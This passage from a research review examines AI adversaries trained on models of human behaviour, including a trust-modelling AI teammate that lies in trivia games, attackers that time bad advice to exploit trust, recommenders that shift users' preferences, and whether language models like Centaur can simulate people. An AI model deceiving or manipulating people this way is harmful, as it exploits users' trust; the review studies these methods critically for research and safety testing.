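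Lu and colleagues then built an attacker that adapts to the person. Its behaviour model is a hidden Markov model, in which a person is always at one of a few levels of trust that nobody can observe directly. After each task, the person may move to another level, with probabilities that depend on their confidence and on whether the AI was under attack. The level affects how likely they are to accept the next recommendation. The attacker estimates the current level from the person's past decisions and looks at most two tasks ahead.

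The team tested this attacker only on simulated people, who followed a hidden Markov model fitted to the bird experiment. When the penalty for attacking was low, it did about as well as attacking every time, and when the penalty was high, it did about as well as never attacking. At penalties in between, it beat both of those strategies, random attacks, and a rule of attacking whenever people were likely to be confident.

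The attacker's model had the same form as the simulated people the attacker faced, an advantage it wouldn't have with real people.

Another problem is the scoring, which gave the attacker half a point whenever a person rejected a recommendation, even one the attacker had made false. In a second simulation, one type of person, when confident, accepted 90% of sound recommendations and 20% of attacked ones. Attacking such a person raises the chance of a rejection from 10% to 80%, which adds 0.35 points to the attacker's expected score. But a person who rejects the attacked recommendation has only refused bad advice. The real damage would come if the attack made the person refuse good advice later, but past attacks had no effect on later decisions in this simulation.

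### A deceptive teammate

Musaffar and colleagues tested their trained attackers on people. Teams of three university students answered 25 trivia questions. In each round, the players first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and discussed the question. Each player then divided points among the three players and the AI according to whom they believed. The team earned the points given to whoever had answered correctly.

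The AI gave the right answer 75% of the time for the first ten rounds, then tried to lower the team's score for the last 15. When it lied, it backed a wrong answer from the team's most accurate player, whom the others had reason to trust.

The team built two versions of the attacker, each with a different model of trust. The cognitive model, based on earlier psychological work, counts right and wrong answers. Before the points are shared out, average trust in a player or the AI is:

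(1 + a × right answers) / (2 + a × right answers + b × wrong answers)

The numbers a and b set how strongly people react to successes and failures. If both are 1, trust in an AI with eight right answers and two wrong ones is 0.75, and another wrong answer lowers it to 0.69. The data-driven model was a small neural network that used the current round and everyone's accuracy over the previous five rounds to predict the division of points.

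The network imitated people better than the cognitive model did. The cognitive model's predictions of how people would divide their points were less accurate than assuming that they gave everyone the same amount.

The data-driven model was also the better basis for an attack. The 13 teams that faced the data-driven attacker scored significantly less in the attacked rounds than teams did without an attack (p below 0.01). The 12 teams that faced the cognitive attacker also scored less, but the drop was not significant (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attackers was significant at the 5% level.

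Players did become suspicious. With the data-driven attacker, they gave the AI's answer steadily fewer points as the attack went on. Musaffar and colleagues argue that this suspicion came too late to prevent the harm. The players didn't learn to rely more on their best teammate, perhaps because the AI kept agreeing with that person's mistakes.

### How much can 25 teams show?

The study involved 75 students, but teammates discussed every question, so their decisions weren't independent. The effective sample size for judging an attack is closer to 25 than to 75.

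With 13 teams measured before and after, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if the drop is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large. With 12 teams, the drop has to be slightly larger. The cognitive attacker could have done harm that the study was too small to confirm, so p = 0.12 doesn't show that it had no effect. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only a large observed difference can reach significance.

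The comparison between the attackers is harder to interpret. With 12 teams in one group and 13 in the other, the smallest detectable difference rises to about 1.2 standard deviations. The attackers also differed in how far ahead they planned and in their objectives, as well as in their models of trust. The cognitive attacker was designed to maximise the harm compared with having no AI, with an extra penalty based on its ratio of right to wrong answers. The data-driven attacker was designed to minimise the score. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result.

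Tiredness or harder questions are unlikely to explain the lower scores, although they can't be ruled out because no team kept an honest AI for all 25 rounds. The paper breaks down 375 rounds (15 teams' worth) by difficulty, and the mix of questions hardly changed after round ten. Average accuracy, weighted by difficulty, went from about 42% to 45%, so if anything the later rounds should have gone slightly better.

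A more important gap is that the study did not compare the trained attackers with an AI that told the same number of lies at random. That comparison would show how much the model of trust added. The honest AI was right far more often than a random liar would be, so the teams would have lost points even if it had merely become unreliable. The study shows that a deceptive adviser can hurt a team, but it is less clear that the adviser needs a model of the team's trust to do so.

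The attack also depends on the AI having the right answer and on everyone finding out after each round who was right, as in a quiz. Musaffar and colleagues believe this dependence makes the attack largely ineffective in real-world settings, where feedback is often late or ambiguous.

### Does the order of the attacks matter?

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue in the position paper *Position* that researchers should judge attacks on AI advisers over a whole sequence of decisions. An obvious error may succeed once but put people off the adviser, which protects them from later attacks. A run of good advice builds trust and makes people more vulnerable to later attacks. Fan and colleagues screened 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that meaningfully addressed human factors.

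The case study simulates ten decisions. The simulated person relies on the AI when their trust in it is above a threshold and otherwise decides alone. In the main simulation, the person is wrong 10% of the time and the AI is wrong 20% of the time.

These figures are enough to work out a simple case, in which one attack always fools a trusting person and then destroys their trust for good:

| Attack | Average error rate over ten decisions |
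|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| On the first decision | 19% |
| On the last decision | 28% |

An early attack helps the person slightly, because it stops them relying on an adviser that is less accurate than they are. A late attack does more harm, but part of that harm comes from the AI's ordinary mistakes. If the AI were more accurate than the person, the early attack would do more harm than the late one.

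When Fan and colleagues allowed any number of attacks, two were more effective than three or more. The best plan put one attack at the start and one at the end, with sound advice in between to restore trust, while two attacks in a row worked worst.

This result depends on numbers the team chose by hand. Trust starts at 0.8, the threshold is 0.7, and after each decision the new trust is 0.8 × old trust + 0.2 × the latest score. In the two-attack analysis, an attacked decision scores 0.3 and a sound one 0.7. If nothing else affects trust, one attack lowers it to exactly 0.70, where it stays, and the person keeps relying on the AI. A second attack immediately afterwards lowers it to 0.62, and sound advice can then bring it close to 0.70 but never reach it. With a threshold of 0.71, a single attack would permanently end the person's reliance.

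The argument about sequence is still plausible, and the selfish adversary in the PNAS trust task also began by building trust. But neither experiment with people and an AI adviser tested it. Lu and colleagues varied which photographs the AI got wrong, and Musaffar and colleagues gave every team its ten honest rounds first. A direct test would give people the same errors in different orders.

Some newer work also uses only simulations. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), for example, trains language models to persuade simulated listeners who weigh evidence in different ways.

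### Checking recommenders before release

The same method can protect people if a company uses it to find out what its own system would do to them. Recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or posts that people see, are obvious candidates for this kind of test. A recommender trained to keep people engaged over the long run may learn to change their tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy.

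*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a model on records of what users saw and chose. A company would then test a new recommender on this model before release to see where users' preferences end up. The paper's baseline is how preferences would change if the recommendations were random.

The researchers tested this on simulated users so that they could check the model's estimates against the users' true preferences. The model learned from histories of ten choices each. A recommender trained for long-run engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. But its recommendations were worth −0.08 when judged by the users' original preferences, compared with 1.99 for the other recommender. When the researchers added a penalty for shifting preferences,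 engagement fell to 5.28, but the value by the original preferences rose to 6.21.

In practice, a company would have to rely on the model's estimates. The team therefore trained recommenders against the model and compared its estimates with the truth, using a total that combines engagement with value under the original and baseline preferences:

| Recommender | Model's estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|
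| Without the penalty | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| With the penalty | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The model ranked the two recommenders correctly, which is enough to choose between them. But its estimate for the manipulative recommender was more than twice the true value, while its estimate for the safer one was nearly right. A company that approved any recommender scoring above a fixed threshold could therefore approve a harmful one. The team had also designed the simulated users so that a recommender would benefit from manipulating them, and real users may differ.

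*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) reports a real deployment. The team, from Woven by Toyota, used a language model to build simulated users, each with a personality, a memory and a daily schedule. The team first checked the simulated users against 55 past experiments on a food recommendation platform, where they predicted engagement better than earlier simulators did.

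The team then used the simulated users to choose a recommender's settings. After release, the average viewing ratio, a measure of engagement, was 0.589, compared with 0.521 for the original settings and 0.535 for settings chosen using a standard accuracy measure. Average satisfaction rose from 3.82 to 4.24.

In this study, optimising a system against simulated people changed what real people did. But it measured engagement and satisfaction, not whether anyone's preferences had shifted, so it doesn't test the kind of screening that Carroll and colleagues propose. A company could use the same simulator to look for manipulation or to get better at manipulating people.

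*PsyBer-Agent* (2026) presents another simulator for checking recommenders before release, and warns of this misuse. It also advises companies not to base a release on simulation alone, and to test in stages with real users where the stakes are high.

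## Why might success against the model not carry over to people?

The two-option adversary in the PNAS study produced a bias of 76.4% in the learner model and 70% in people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that this transfer gap arose because the people tested differed from the people modelled. That may be right, but at least three other things could produce the same gap. The adversary may have created situations that the training data didn't cover, it may have exploited mistakes in the model, or the model may have described an average person unlike most individuals.

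### Situations missing from the training data

The trust task is a clear case of covariate shift, in which a model is given inputs unlike those it was trained on. The selfish adversary learned, roughly, to build trust and then cut repayments. If the random trustee in the training data chose from the same five repayment shares as the adversary, only about one game in 15,600 would open with, for example, three repayments of 75% and then three of nothing, and the training data had only 232 games.

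The learner model gives probabilities even for a game unlike those in its training data. It extrapolates from the games it has seen, without data on what people would choose in the new one. Researchers who train reinforcement learning systems on fixed datasets call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. Training an adversary against the model makes the problem worse. If the model overestimates how much people would invest after a betrayal, the adversary earns extra points in that situation and learns to create it more often.

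A closed-loop experiment already collects the data needed to test whether the learner model's probabilities stay accurate under attack, since the model assigns one to each option before every real choice. Researchers can take the trials where the model gave the target a probability of 80% to 90% and check whether people chose it that often. They should run the same check on new people from the same pool who play without an adversary. If the probabilities are accurate in ordinary play but wrong under attack, covariate shift is the likely cause.

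Comparing the average loss would be less reliable. A person who has settled on the target is easy to predict, so the loss can drop during an attack even when the model's probabilities have become less accurate.

### Mistakes that the adversary selects

A model can also be wrong about familiar situations, and training favours adversaries that benefit from its errors. Suppose 100 candidate adversaries would each produce a bias of 65% in people, and the model's estimates of that bias have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the candidate with the highest estimate will score about 72.5% on the model but only 65% on people. The whole 7.5-point gap arises because the same estimates are used both to choose the candidate and to score it.

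The PNAS team chose the best of 162 candidates this way. Many of them were the same adversary at different stages of training, so their errors were probably similar, which would make the effect smaller than in this example.

An adversary may rely on quirks of the particular model it was trained against. To measure this, researchers can split the training data in two and fit a learner model to each half. They then train the adversary on one model and score it on the other. The larger the drop in the bias it produces, the more it relied on the first model's quirks. This test needs no new participants, but it can't detect mistakes that both models share.

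### Different people, and people who differ

Groups of participants can differ in how attentive they are. If 24% of the people tested in the two-option task had clicked at random and everyone else had behaved as the model predicted, the average bias would have been 70%, which alone would explain the gap. Dezfouli and colleagues excluded nobody from this task. But the training data presumably included some inattentive people too, so this explanation requires the new group to have had many more of them.

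Researchers could check this by collecting ordinary play from the new group, retraining the model on it, and running the same adversary in simulation. If the simulated bias dropped to about 70%, that would suggest the gap comes from differences between the new group and the original one.

Even within one group, averaging across people can hide a weakness. If half the people repeat a rewarded choice 90% of the time and the other half repeat it 10% of the time, a model that uses only the last trial would predict a 50% chance of repeating it. An adversary trained against that model would find nothing to exploit, even though each person is easy to steer.

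A recurrent network can adjust to a person's early trials, but it starts from the average person and can learn a rare type only if the data contain enough examples.

Researchers can compare how much individual results vary among simulated and real players. If simulated players all end up near 75% while real ones range from 40% to 95%, the model has missed differences between people. Researchers can then fit a separate model to each subgroup and test whether it predicts that group's bias.

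| Possible cause | Test | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Compare the model's probabilities with people's choices, with and without the adversary | Accurate in ordinary play, wrong under attack |
| Exploited model errors | Score the adversary on a model fitted to other people's data | A large drop on the other model |
| Different people | Retrain the model on ordinary play from the new group | The simulated bias falls to the human level |
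| Averaged individuals | Compare the spread of results in simulation and in people | Real people vary much more |

A gap can have several causes at once, so more than one test may come out positive.

### Good forecasts and poor imitation

While the adversary trains, the learner model runs on its own past choices and has to behave like a person, which takes generative accuracy. When the model follows a real player, it only has to predict the player's next choice, which takes predictive accuracy. The training loss measures only predictive accuracy.

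In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues illustrate the difference with a reversal task. One option pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 trials, the odds swap without warning. People usually change their preference within several trials. A model could instead ignore rewards and repeat its last choice with a fixed probability.

If a person repeats their last choice 90% of the time, this model's average loss is about 0.33, less than half the 0.69 that guessing would give. Its large errors come when the person switches, but on the next trial it receives the person's new choice and predicts well again. When the model runs alone, it receives no such correction, and it stays with one option for long stretches whether or not that option is rewarded.

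An adversary could learn nothing about rewards from this model. If the model's first choice is random, it picks the target half the time on average under every schedule. Any difference between two adversaries' scores would be due to chance.

Wilson and Collins describe a case in which a model that repeats past choices regardless of reward fits the data better than one that responds to rewards. The second model repeats its last choice if it won and switches if it lost. It predicts choices less accurately, but unlike the first, it changes its preference after the options' reward odds swap. Wilson and Collins advise simulating any fitted model and analysing its choices in the same way as people's.

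A simulated model can also perform too well. In another of Wilson and Collins's examples, a learner can't see the cues that indicate which action will be rewarded. A model that uses those cues predicts the learner's choices well, but makes better choices than the learner when it runs alone. An adversary trained against such a model could miss mistakes that real players make.

Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur, a language model trained on human choices, was better at predicting people's choices than at reproducing their behavior when it played alone. Researchers could test the PNAS model for the same problem by letting it play the original schedules alone, then comparing its runs of repeated choices and its switching after rewards with people's. A model that fails this check is poorly suited to training an adversary, but even one that passes may respond differently from people under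 attack, because the check doesn't cover the schedules an adversary would use.

### Weaknesses that a human test can't reveal

A learner model may miss some human weaknesses, or have weaknesses that people don't share. Testing the finished adversary on people exposes the weaknesses they don't share, because the attack fails or works less well than expected.

Testing the adversary's tactics on people can't reveal human weaknesses that the model doesn't reproduce. A tactic that would work only on people gets the adversary no reward in training, so the adversary doesn't learn it and the researchers never test it on anyone.

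A small transfer gap between results against the model and results against people shows only that the model is roughly right about the tactics the adversary chose. Suppose the model predicts a bias of 72% for one tactic and 55% for another, while the true figures for people are 68% and 80%. The adversary learns the first tactic because its predicted bias is higher, and the test on people shows a transfer gap of only four points. That test misses the second tactic, which is the more serious weakness and which the model underestimates by 25 points.

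Someone who wants to prove that people can be steered needs only one successful attack, so missed weaknesses matter much less to them than to a company checking that its product is safe. If an attack has little effect on the model, the company can't tell from that result whether people are also hard to steer.

To look for weaknesses that the learner model misses, researchers need to test people with attacks that didn't come from that model. These could be hand-designed schedules, adversaries trained on another kind of model, or schedules for which two models make very different predictions. Researchers would then check whether the learner model had predicted the results.

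### How weakly altered pictures transfer

The transfer gap is more extreme in image recognition. In one experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, 389 people compared two versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, one altered to make networks label it a cat and the other to make them label it a truck. In some blocks of trials, people chose which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck.

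Both pictures show the same omelette, so the obvious content can't determine the answer, and someone unaffected by the alterations would match the networks half the time. Asking both questions about the same pair also rules out a preference for the sharper or cleaner picture as an explanation, because people with that preference would pick the same picture both times.

In the condition with the smallest changes, no colour value of any pixel moved by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. People's choices followed the alteration 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a neural network, even though that network was not used to compute the changes. Measured from 50%, the effect on people was about 6% as large as the effect on the network. It was still unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002), and it grew when the changes were bigger.

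Lapses of attention explain a little of the difference, since a person who isn't looking will be right half the time by chance. Veerabadran and colleagues put more weight on differences between the networks and human vision. The networks learn from a narrower range of images and only have to label them, while people use vision for many purposes. Most of the networks also don't explicitly represent depth or separate objects, and they pass information in only one direction, whereas the visual cortex has many feedback connections.

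There is some evidence that alterations transfer better to people when they come from a more human-like network. The researchers compared a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a picture, with a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of a picture and relies somewhat more on shape. People's choices matched the alterations 51.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 52.5% for the self-attention network, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.062). But when people compared the two kinds of altered picture directly, they clearly favored the self-attention network's pictures as more like the target.

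The two-option adversary kept about three-quarters of its effect when used on people, probably because its learner model was trained on human choices in the same task. The image networks, by contrast, were trained to give correct labels, not to reproduce human mistakes.

### From simulated students to real ones

Education has a longer record of training policies on a model and then testing them on people. Since the 1960s, researchers have fitted models of learning to students' past answers and used them to choose each student's next exercise. By 2019, at least three dozen studies had compared such policies with alternatives on real students. The trained policy beat every alternative in just over half of them, although the alternative was often a random order of exercises.

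Trained policies worked best for flashcards, where psychologists already had good models of memory and forgetting. They did not clearly outperform the alternatives in subjects where lessons build on one another, such as mathematics.

A teaching policy that does well on student models can fail with real pupils, as happened with a fractions tutor for fourth and fifth graders. The new policy gave the quickest exercises first and skipped those whose skills a pupil had apparently mastered. Most of the designers' student models predicted that it would add at least one point on a 16-point test. In a trial with 220 pupils, those taught with the new policy averaged 7.97 points, compared with 8.12 under the old one.

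The models estimated how long each exercise would take using data from earlier pupils, who had usually done a lot of practice before reaching the exercises they finished quickly. The policy caused covariate shift by changing this order, and pupils who got those exercises at the start took much longer. The new pupils were also quite different from those in the earlier data.

Language models now play the students in many of these simulations. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated students with real ones in mathematics tutoring. Prompting a language model to act as a student worked poorly, and although training it further on real dialogues worked much better, the imitation was still limited. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that a tutor optimised against one simulator can learn shortcuts that work only on that simulator.

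Simulations can overestimate or underestimate how well a system will do with people. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) compares simulated tests of an AI tutor with a classroom pilot. The simulation accurately predicted how the tutor would handle simple questions but overestimated the tutoring mode, where a single overall score had hidden an effect on students with less knowledge. On another measure, students rated the system more highly than the simulation had. The study tested an existing tutor, so its results don't include the extra errors that optimising against the simulation could add.

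### Smaller models and penalties

The PNAS study relied on small networks as a remedy but didn't measure how much they helped. A small network may be unable to represent an unusual habit, so it could have fewer false weaknesses but miss more real ones.

A policy based on a simpler model of people can be less robust when their behavior differs from the data. In *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*, Zainal Azhar, Segal and Gal built student models from the records of a large Korean platform for learning English. Describing students in more detail didn't always improve a teaching policy's expected results, but it made the policy more robust when the researchers changed the simulated students to learn better or worse than those in the data. The policy's performance fell most when the simulated students were weaker learners.

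Another remedy is to penalise the adversary for relying on choices that the data don't cover. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a method called conservative Q-learning. It adds a penalty to the squared error that ordinary deep Q-learning reduces:

penalty = c × [log(sum of exp(Q) over all possible choices) − Q of the choice in the data]

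The number c sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the data for some situation contain only one of two possible choices. The network values that choice at 5 points and the untried one at 8. With c = 1, the penalty is log(exp(5) + exp(8)) − 5, or about 3.05. If training lowers the untried choice's value to 4, the penalty falls to 0.31. So an untried choice can't keep a high value just because the data contain no evidence against it.

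Hong and colleagues tested the approach in a two-player cooking game. Their system learned from records of people playing together, none of which showed anyone successfully influencing their partner for the new task. It could still combine behaviour from different games. For example, if a player left a plate on a counter in one game and someone picked up a plate because it was close in another, the system could learn to put a plate near its partner to get them to serve the soup. The trained system steered human partners toward better performance, even on new tasks.

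This shows that a penalised system can still discover ways to influence people. It doesn't show how much the penalty would reduce the transfer gap in the PNAS method, because Hong and colleagues' system learned directly from the records, without a learner model. Dezfouli and colleagues mention this kind of training as an alternative to their own, but they see an advantage in keeping the learner model because researchers can interpret the adversary's tactics by watching how the model responds.

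Zainal Azhar and colleagues tried a similar penalty with a student model, strongly reducing the rewards for combinations of situation and exercise that never appeared in the records. The resulting policy relied more on choices that were well supported by the records, with no loss in expected performance. They evaluated it only on existing data, so it is unknown whether it would have taught real students better.

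A penalty discourages unusual tactics, including any that would work on people. It makes sense when a failed attempt would have serious consequences, but in a search for unknown weaknesses, it could exclude the most interesting ones.

### Attacking several models at once

An adversary that has to succeed against several models can't depend on the quirks of one. For the two-option task, researchers could train it against a recurrent network, a Q-learner and CATIE together, and score it by its average bias or by its worst result. Scoring by the worst result protects better against false weaknesses, but the adversary would give up any tactic that failed on even one model. That could make it much weaker, since adversaries built for one kind of learner lost most of their effect on another.

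The vision study offers a hint that using several networks helps. Alterations computed on a set of networks shifted people's choices by about five to seven percentage points on average, while those computed on a single network shifted them by 1.5 or 2.5 points. These figures come from separate experiments that weren't designed to compare one network with many, so other differences may have contributed to the gap.

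Using many models helps only if their errors differ. The designers of the fractions tutor checked their policy against a range of student models, but every model included the same mistaken assumption about how long exercises would take.

### Retraining on data gathered under attack

The most direct way to address covariate shift is to collect the missing data. Researchers test the adversary on people, add those people's choices to the training data, retrain the learner model and train a new adversary against it. If the old adversary exploited a weakness that the model has but people don't, the new data should correct the model in that situation. The new adversary may then find another error, so the researchers repeat the process until the adversary produces the desired behaviour in people. Dezfouli and colleagues propose this procedure for designing experiments and conjecture that it "will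 often converge", but they didn't try it.

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, by Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), comes closest to a test. Four players receive money from a shared pool and decide how much to return. The returned money grows by 40%, but the pool can never hold more than its initial 200 units. A manager trained to maximise the total the players take home decides how much each player receives.

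In one study, recurrent networks first learned to imitate people from several hundred games with a range of sharing rules, which gave them more varied training data than a single rule would have. Real groups then earned about 150% more under a manager trained against these imitation players than under the best of three simple rules. The imitation players' forecasts closely matched the human results, and their predictions were also accurate for a hand-designed rule that wasn't in their training data.

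That new rule earned people about as much as the trained manager did. Koster and colleagues retrained the imitation players on data from 453 more groups, some of which had played under the trained manager. The manager they trained against these players earned people more than the hand-designed rule (p < 0.05) but shared the money less equally.

This is encouraging evidence for retraining, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the team compared the retrained manager with the hand-designed rule, not with the original manager. The later comparison also used 80 groups for each rule, twice as many as the earlier one, so it could detect a smaller advantage. A single repeat isn't enough to establish that the process converges.

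*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* describes the same cycle for a game about sharing public funds, with imitation players that also vote on the rules. Training in simulation has carried over to people in another group game. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a planner to recommend which players should be linked. The final cooperation rate was 77.7% in groups with the planner and 42.8% in groups whose links stayed fixed. All these systems were designed to help the group, so people had little reason to resist them.

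Retraining mainly corrects weaknesses that the model has but people don't. It can also reveal a human weakness missing from the model if people respond unexpectedly during a test, but the adversary isn't trained to create the situations where that would happen. Adding some random or hand-designed schedules to each round would make such discoveries more likely.

People may also change. *Deep mechanism design* warns that if they adapt about as quickly as the system does, the system will always be fitted to their past behaviour. One solution the paper describes is to train the system against simulated players who adapt quickly to each version of it, while the system changes slowly over many batches of players. The frozen learner model in the PNAS study can't adapt in this way.

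Koster and colleagues tested people over three games in a row. Groups' earnings under the retrained manager rose from the first game to the third, so the manager became more effective as players gained experience. A harmful adversary might become less effective, because players who lost money in one game would have a reason to behave differently in the next.

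## Can language models stand in for the people?

Each learner model in the PNAS study worked for a single task. To attack people in a fourth task, Dezfouli and colleagues would have needed another set of players and another network. A language model might save that effort, because it accepts any task described in words and has already learned from a vast amount of text about how people behave. It can also hold a conversation, so an adversary that works by flattering or arguing with people could practise on it, but not on a small recurrent network whose only output is the probability of pressing left.

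### One model for 160 experiments

The best-known candidate is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Peter Dayan, who co-wrote the PNAS paper, was on the team.

The team assembled a dataset, Psych-101, of 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, and rewrote each person's session as text. Each transcript starts with the instructions, then records what the person saw, chose and received on each trial. The team trained Llama on these transcripts with the same log loss as the recurrent networks, counted only at the words that record a person's choice. They did not change Llama's original weights, but added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

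The table gives the average loss per response, where lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Hand-written models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

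In the first row, Centaur's loss corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the hand-written models. Centaur beat those models in all but one experiment.

The hand-written models had two disadvantages. The team fitted one set of parameters to everybody, although psychologists usually fit each person separately. For a changed task, the team reused parameters from the most similar experiment in the training data, which may be why the model for three options did hardly better than guessing (a loss of 1.10). Centaur's result is still impressive, because its training data included slot-machine tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with three. None of the networks from the PNAS study could be run on the new version.

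Binz and colleagues propose using Centaur to try out experiments before running them on people. For example, a researcher could look for the design with the largest effect or work out how many participants a study needs. The version published in Nature, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), keeps the claim that Centaur can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

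Training an adversary is an extreme case of this proposal because it involves testing many thousands of designs in simulation, while a psychologist might compare five.

### Left to play alone

An adversary needs an imitator with good generative accuracy. Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur's by letting it play three tasks alone.

The first was the reversal task, where the odds swap after 50 trials. Centaur predicted people's choices better than plain Llama did. When it played alone, however, it shifted only weakly to the other option after the swap. In some of the 32 runs it never switched, and in others it chose each option 40% to 60% of the time, as if it were choosing at random. Plain Llama reversed more convincingly.

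In this test, Centaur had to predict choices generated by a formula, essentially a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.5 and a β of 2.5. So the test doesn't measure how well Centaur predicts people in this task, or exactly how far its reversals differ from theirs. But a player who chooses an option that gives a reward 20% of the time for 50 trials in a row isn't behaving like most people.

The second task, a game that Luo and colleagues also studied, did use human data. Players get either one free choice or six. People with six choices left are more willing to pass up the option that looks better, because they can still use what they learn about the other one. Centaur's training data included this game, and it predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, though the comparison used only six people. When Centaur played on its own, it was no more willing to pass up the better-looking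 option in long games than in short ones, and its choices did not improve over the six free plays as people's did.

The third task, card sorting, was new to Centaur. Players match cards by colour, shape or number, and must work out from feedback which rule applies and when it has changed. A specialised model predicted and imitated the student players better than Centaur did. Centaur made many more errors than the students did, both by keeping a rule that had stopped working and by dropping one that still worked.

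Binz and colleagues had also run simulations, with more favorable results. In the game with short and long horizons, they found that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. They looked at the distribution of total rewards and of a fitted exploration score, while Namazova and colleagues looked at the share of best choices at each point in the game. A model could do well on the first kind of measure and badly on the second. The second matters more for training an adversary, which has to decide what to do on each trial.

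Centaur's developers don't appear to have published a formal reply, although Namazova and colleagues thank Binz for advice on using and evaluating the model.

### What an adversary would learn from Centaur

Suppose that in the two-option task, a simulated player always gets stuck on the target after a few early rewards. If it picks the target on half of the first four trials and on every trial after that, the bias is 98%. The adversary would score very well but learn very little, because once the player is stuck, every way of placing the remaining rewards earns the same score. Training would not teach it to hide the other option's rewards or to win back a player who strays, so a real player who kept exploring would soon find those rewards.

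In runs where the model ignores rewards, by contrast, the adversary could not affect its own score, so those games would only add noise.

The missing horizon effect could lead the adversary to time rewards badly. People have most reason to explore when many choices remain, so an adversary should be especially careful about placing unwanted rewards early. It cannot learn this from a simulated player that explores just as much at trial 95 as at trial 5.

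Training an adversary against Centaur also poses practical problems. The PNAS adversary took only ten internal numbers as input, but Centaur's record of the game is the transcript, so an adversary would need to process that or a compressed version of it. One training run in the PNAS study could take 900,000 steps, and with Centaur each step would need a response from a model with 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues also made a smaller version, Minitaur, with 8 billion parameters, but it is less reliable on unfamiliar tasks.

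### Does Centaur need to know the task?

A language model's main advantage over a small network is that it can read the instructions for a new task. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested whether Centaur uses them, on the four tasks where it had matched people best. When the researchers deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the hand-written models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the sequence of past choices, it still beat those models on two. Its predictions got worse in all three conditions, so it was making some use of the removed text.

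I don't think ignoring the instructions is a serious fault in a familiar task. The recurrent networks in the PNAS study never received any instructions, yet they were good enough to train an adversary that worked on people. The fault does matter in a new task, where Centaur has no human examples to rely on and a general imitator would save the most work.

The result with past choices alone is more troubling. If a model can predict well from whether people tend to repeat or alternate, a good score is weak evidence that it responds properly to rewards, which are the only thing the adversary controls in the two-option task.

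Even correct instructions may leave out part of the original experiment. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, point out that the people in Psych-101 did the original experiments, often with pictures and time limits, while Centaur reads a description. Nobody has tested whether people behave the same way when given the text version. Their example is the go/no-go task, for which Psych-101 has about 150,000 trials from 463 people. The PNAS adversary for this task exploited people's growing difficulty in withholding a response as time went on. Centaur could learn this trend from the records, but it doesn't get tired, and it is unclear whether the trend it predicts would change as it would in people if an adversary changed the order of the shapes.

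Much of the criticism of Centaur is about a different claim, that it is a step toward a unified theory of the mind. Orr and colleagues object that it proposes no mental mechanisms and could probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, including behaviour that no human shows. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) found that other language models, not trained on one well-known learning task, could fit people's choices in it about as well as Centaur if they could look up information about how the task works.

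An adversary can practise on a model that predicts people's behaviour without explaining how the mind works. Namazova and colleagues make a similar point with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. But AlphaFold's users can check its predictions against many measured proteins, whereas records of people under attack are scarce. We would have more reason to trust a model's predictions about people under attack if its mechanism matched the human one.

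Binz and colleagues have invited other researchers to help build a larger dataset, Psych-201. They want it to include participants' ages, personalities and backgrounds, so that a model could learn how individuals differ.

### Twins built from survey answers

Other researchers have tried to imitate individuals without retraining a model, by giving an ordinary language model a long record of one person's answers and asking it to respond as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of these "digital twins". Each twin received its person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and money, which had taken the person almost two and a half hours to give. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with the same people and put the same questions to their twins. 1,784 people took part, and the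 researchers compared their answers with the twins' on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| None (answers picked at random) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full record of answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

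Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so an answer one point off on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. Adding hundreds of personal answers to 14 demographic facts improved accuracy by practically nothing. The personal answers helped more in telling people apart, but the correlation was 0.20, so the twins' answers accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people.

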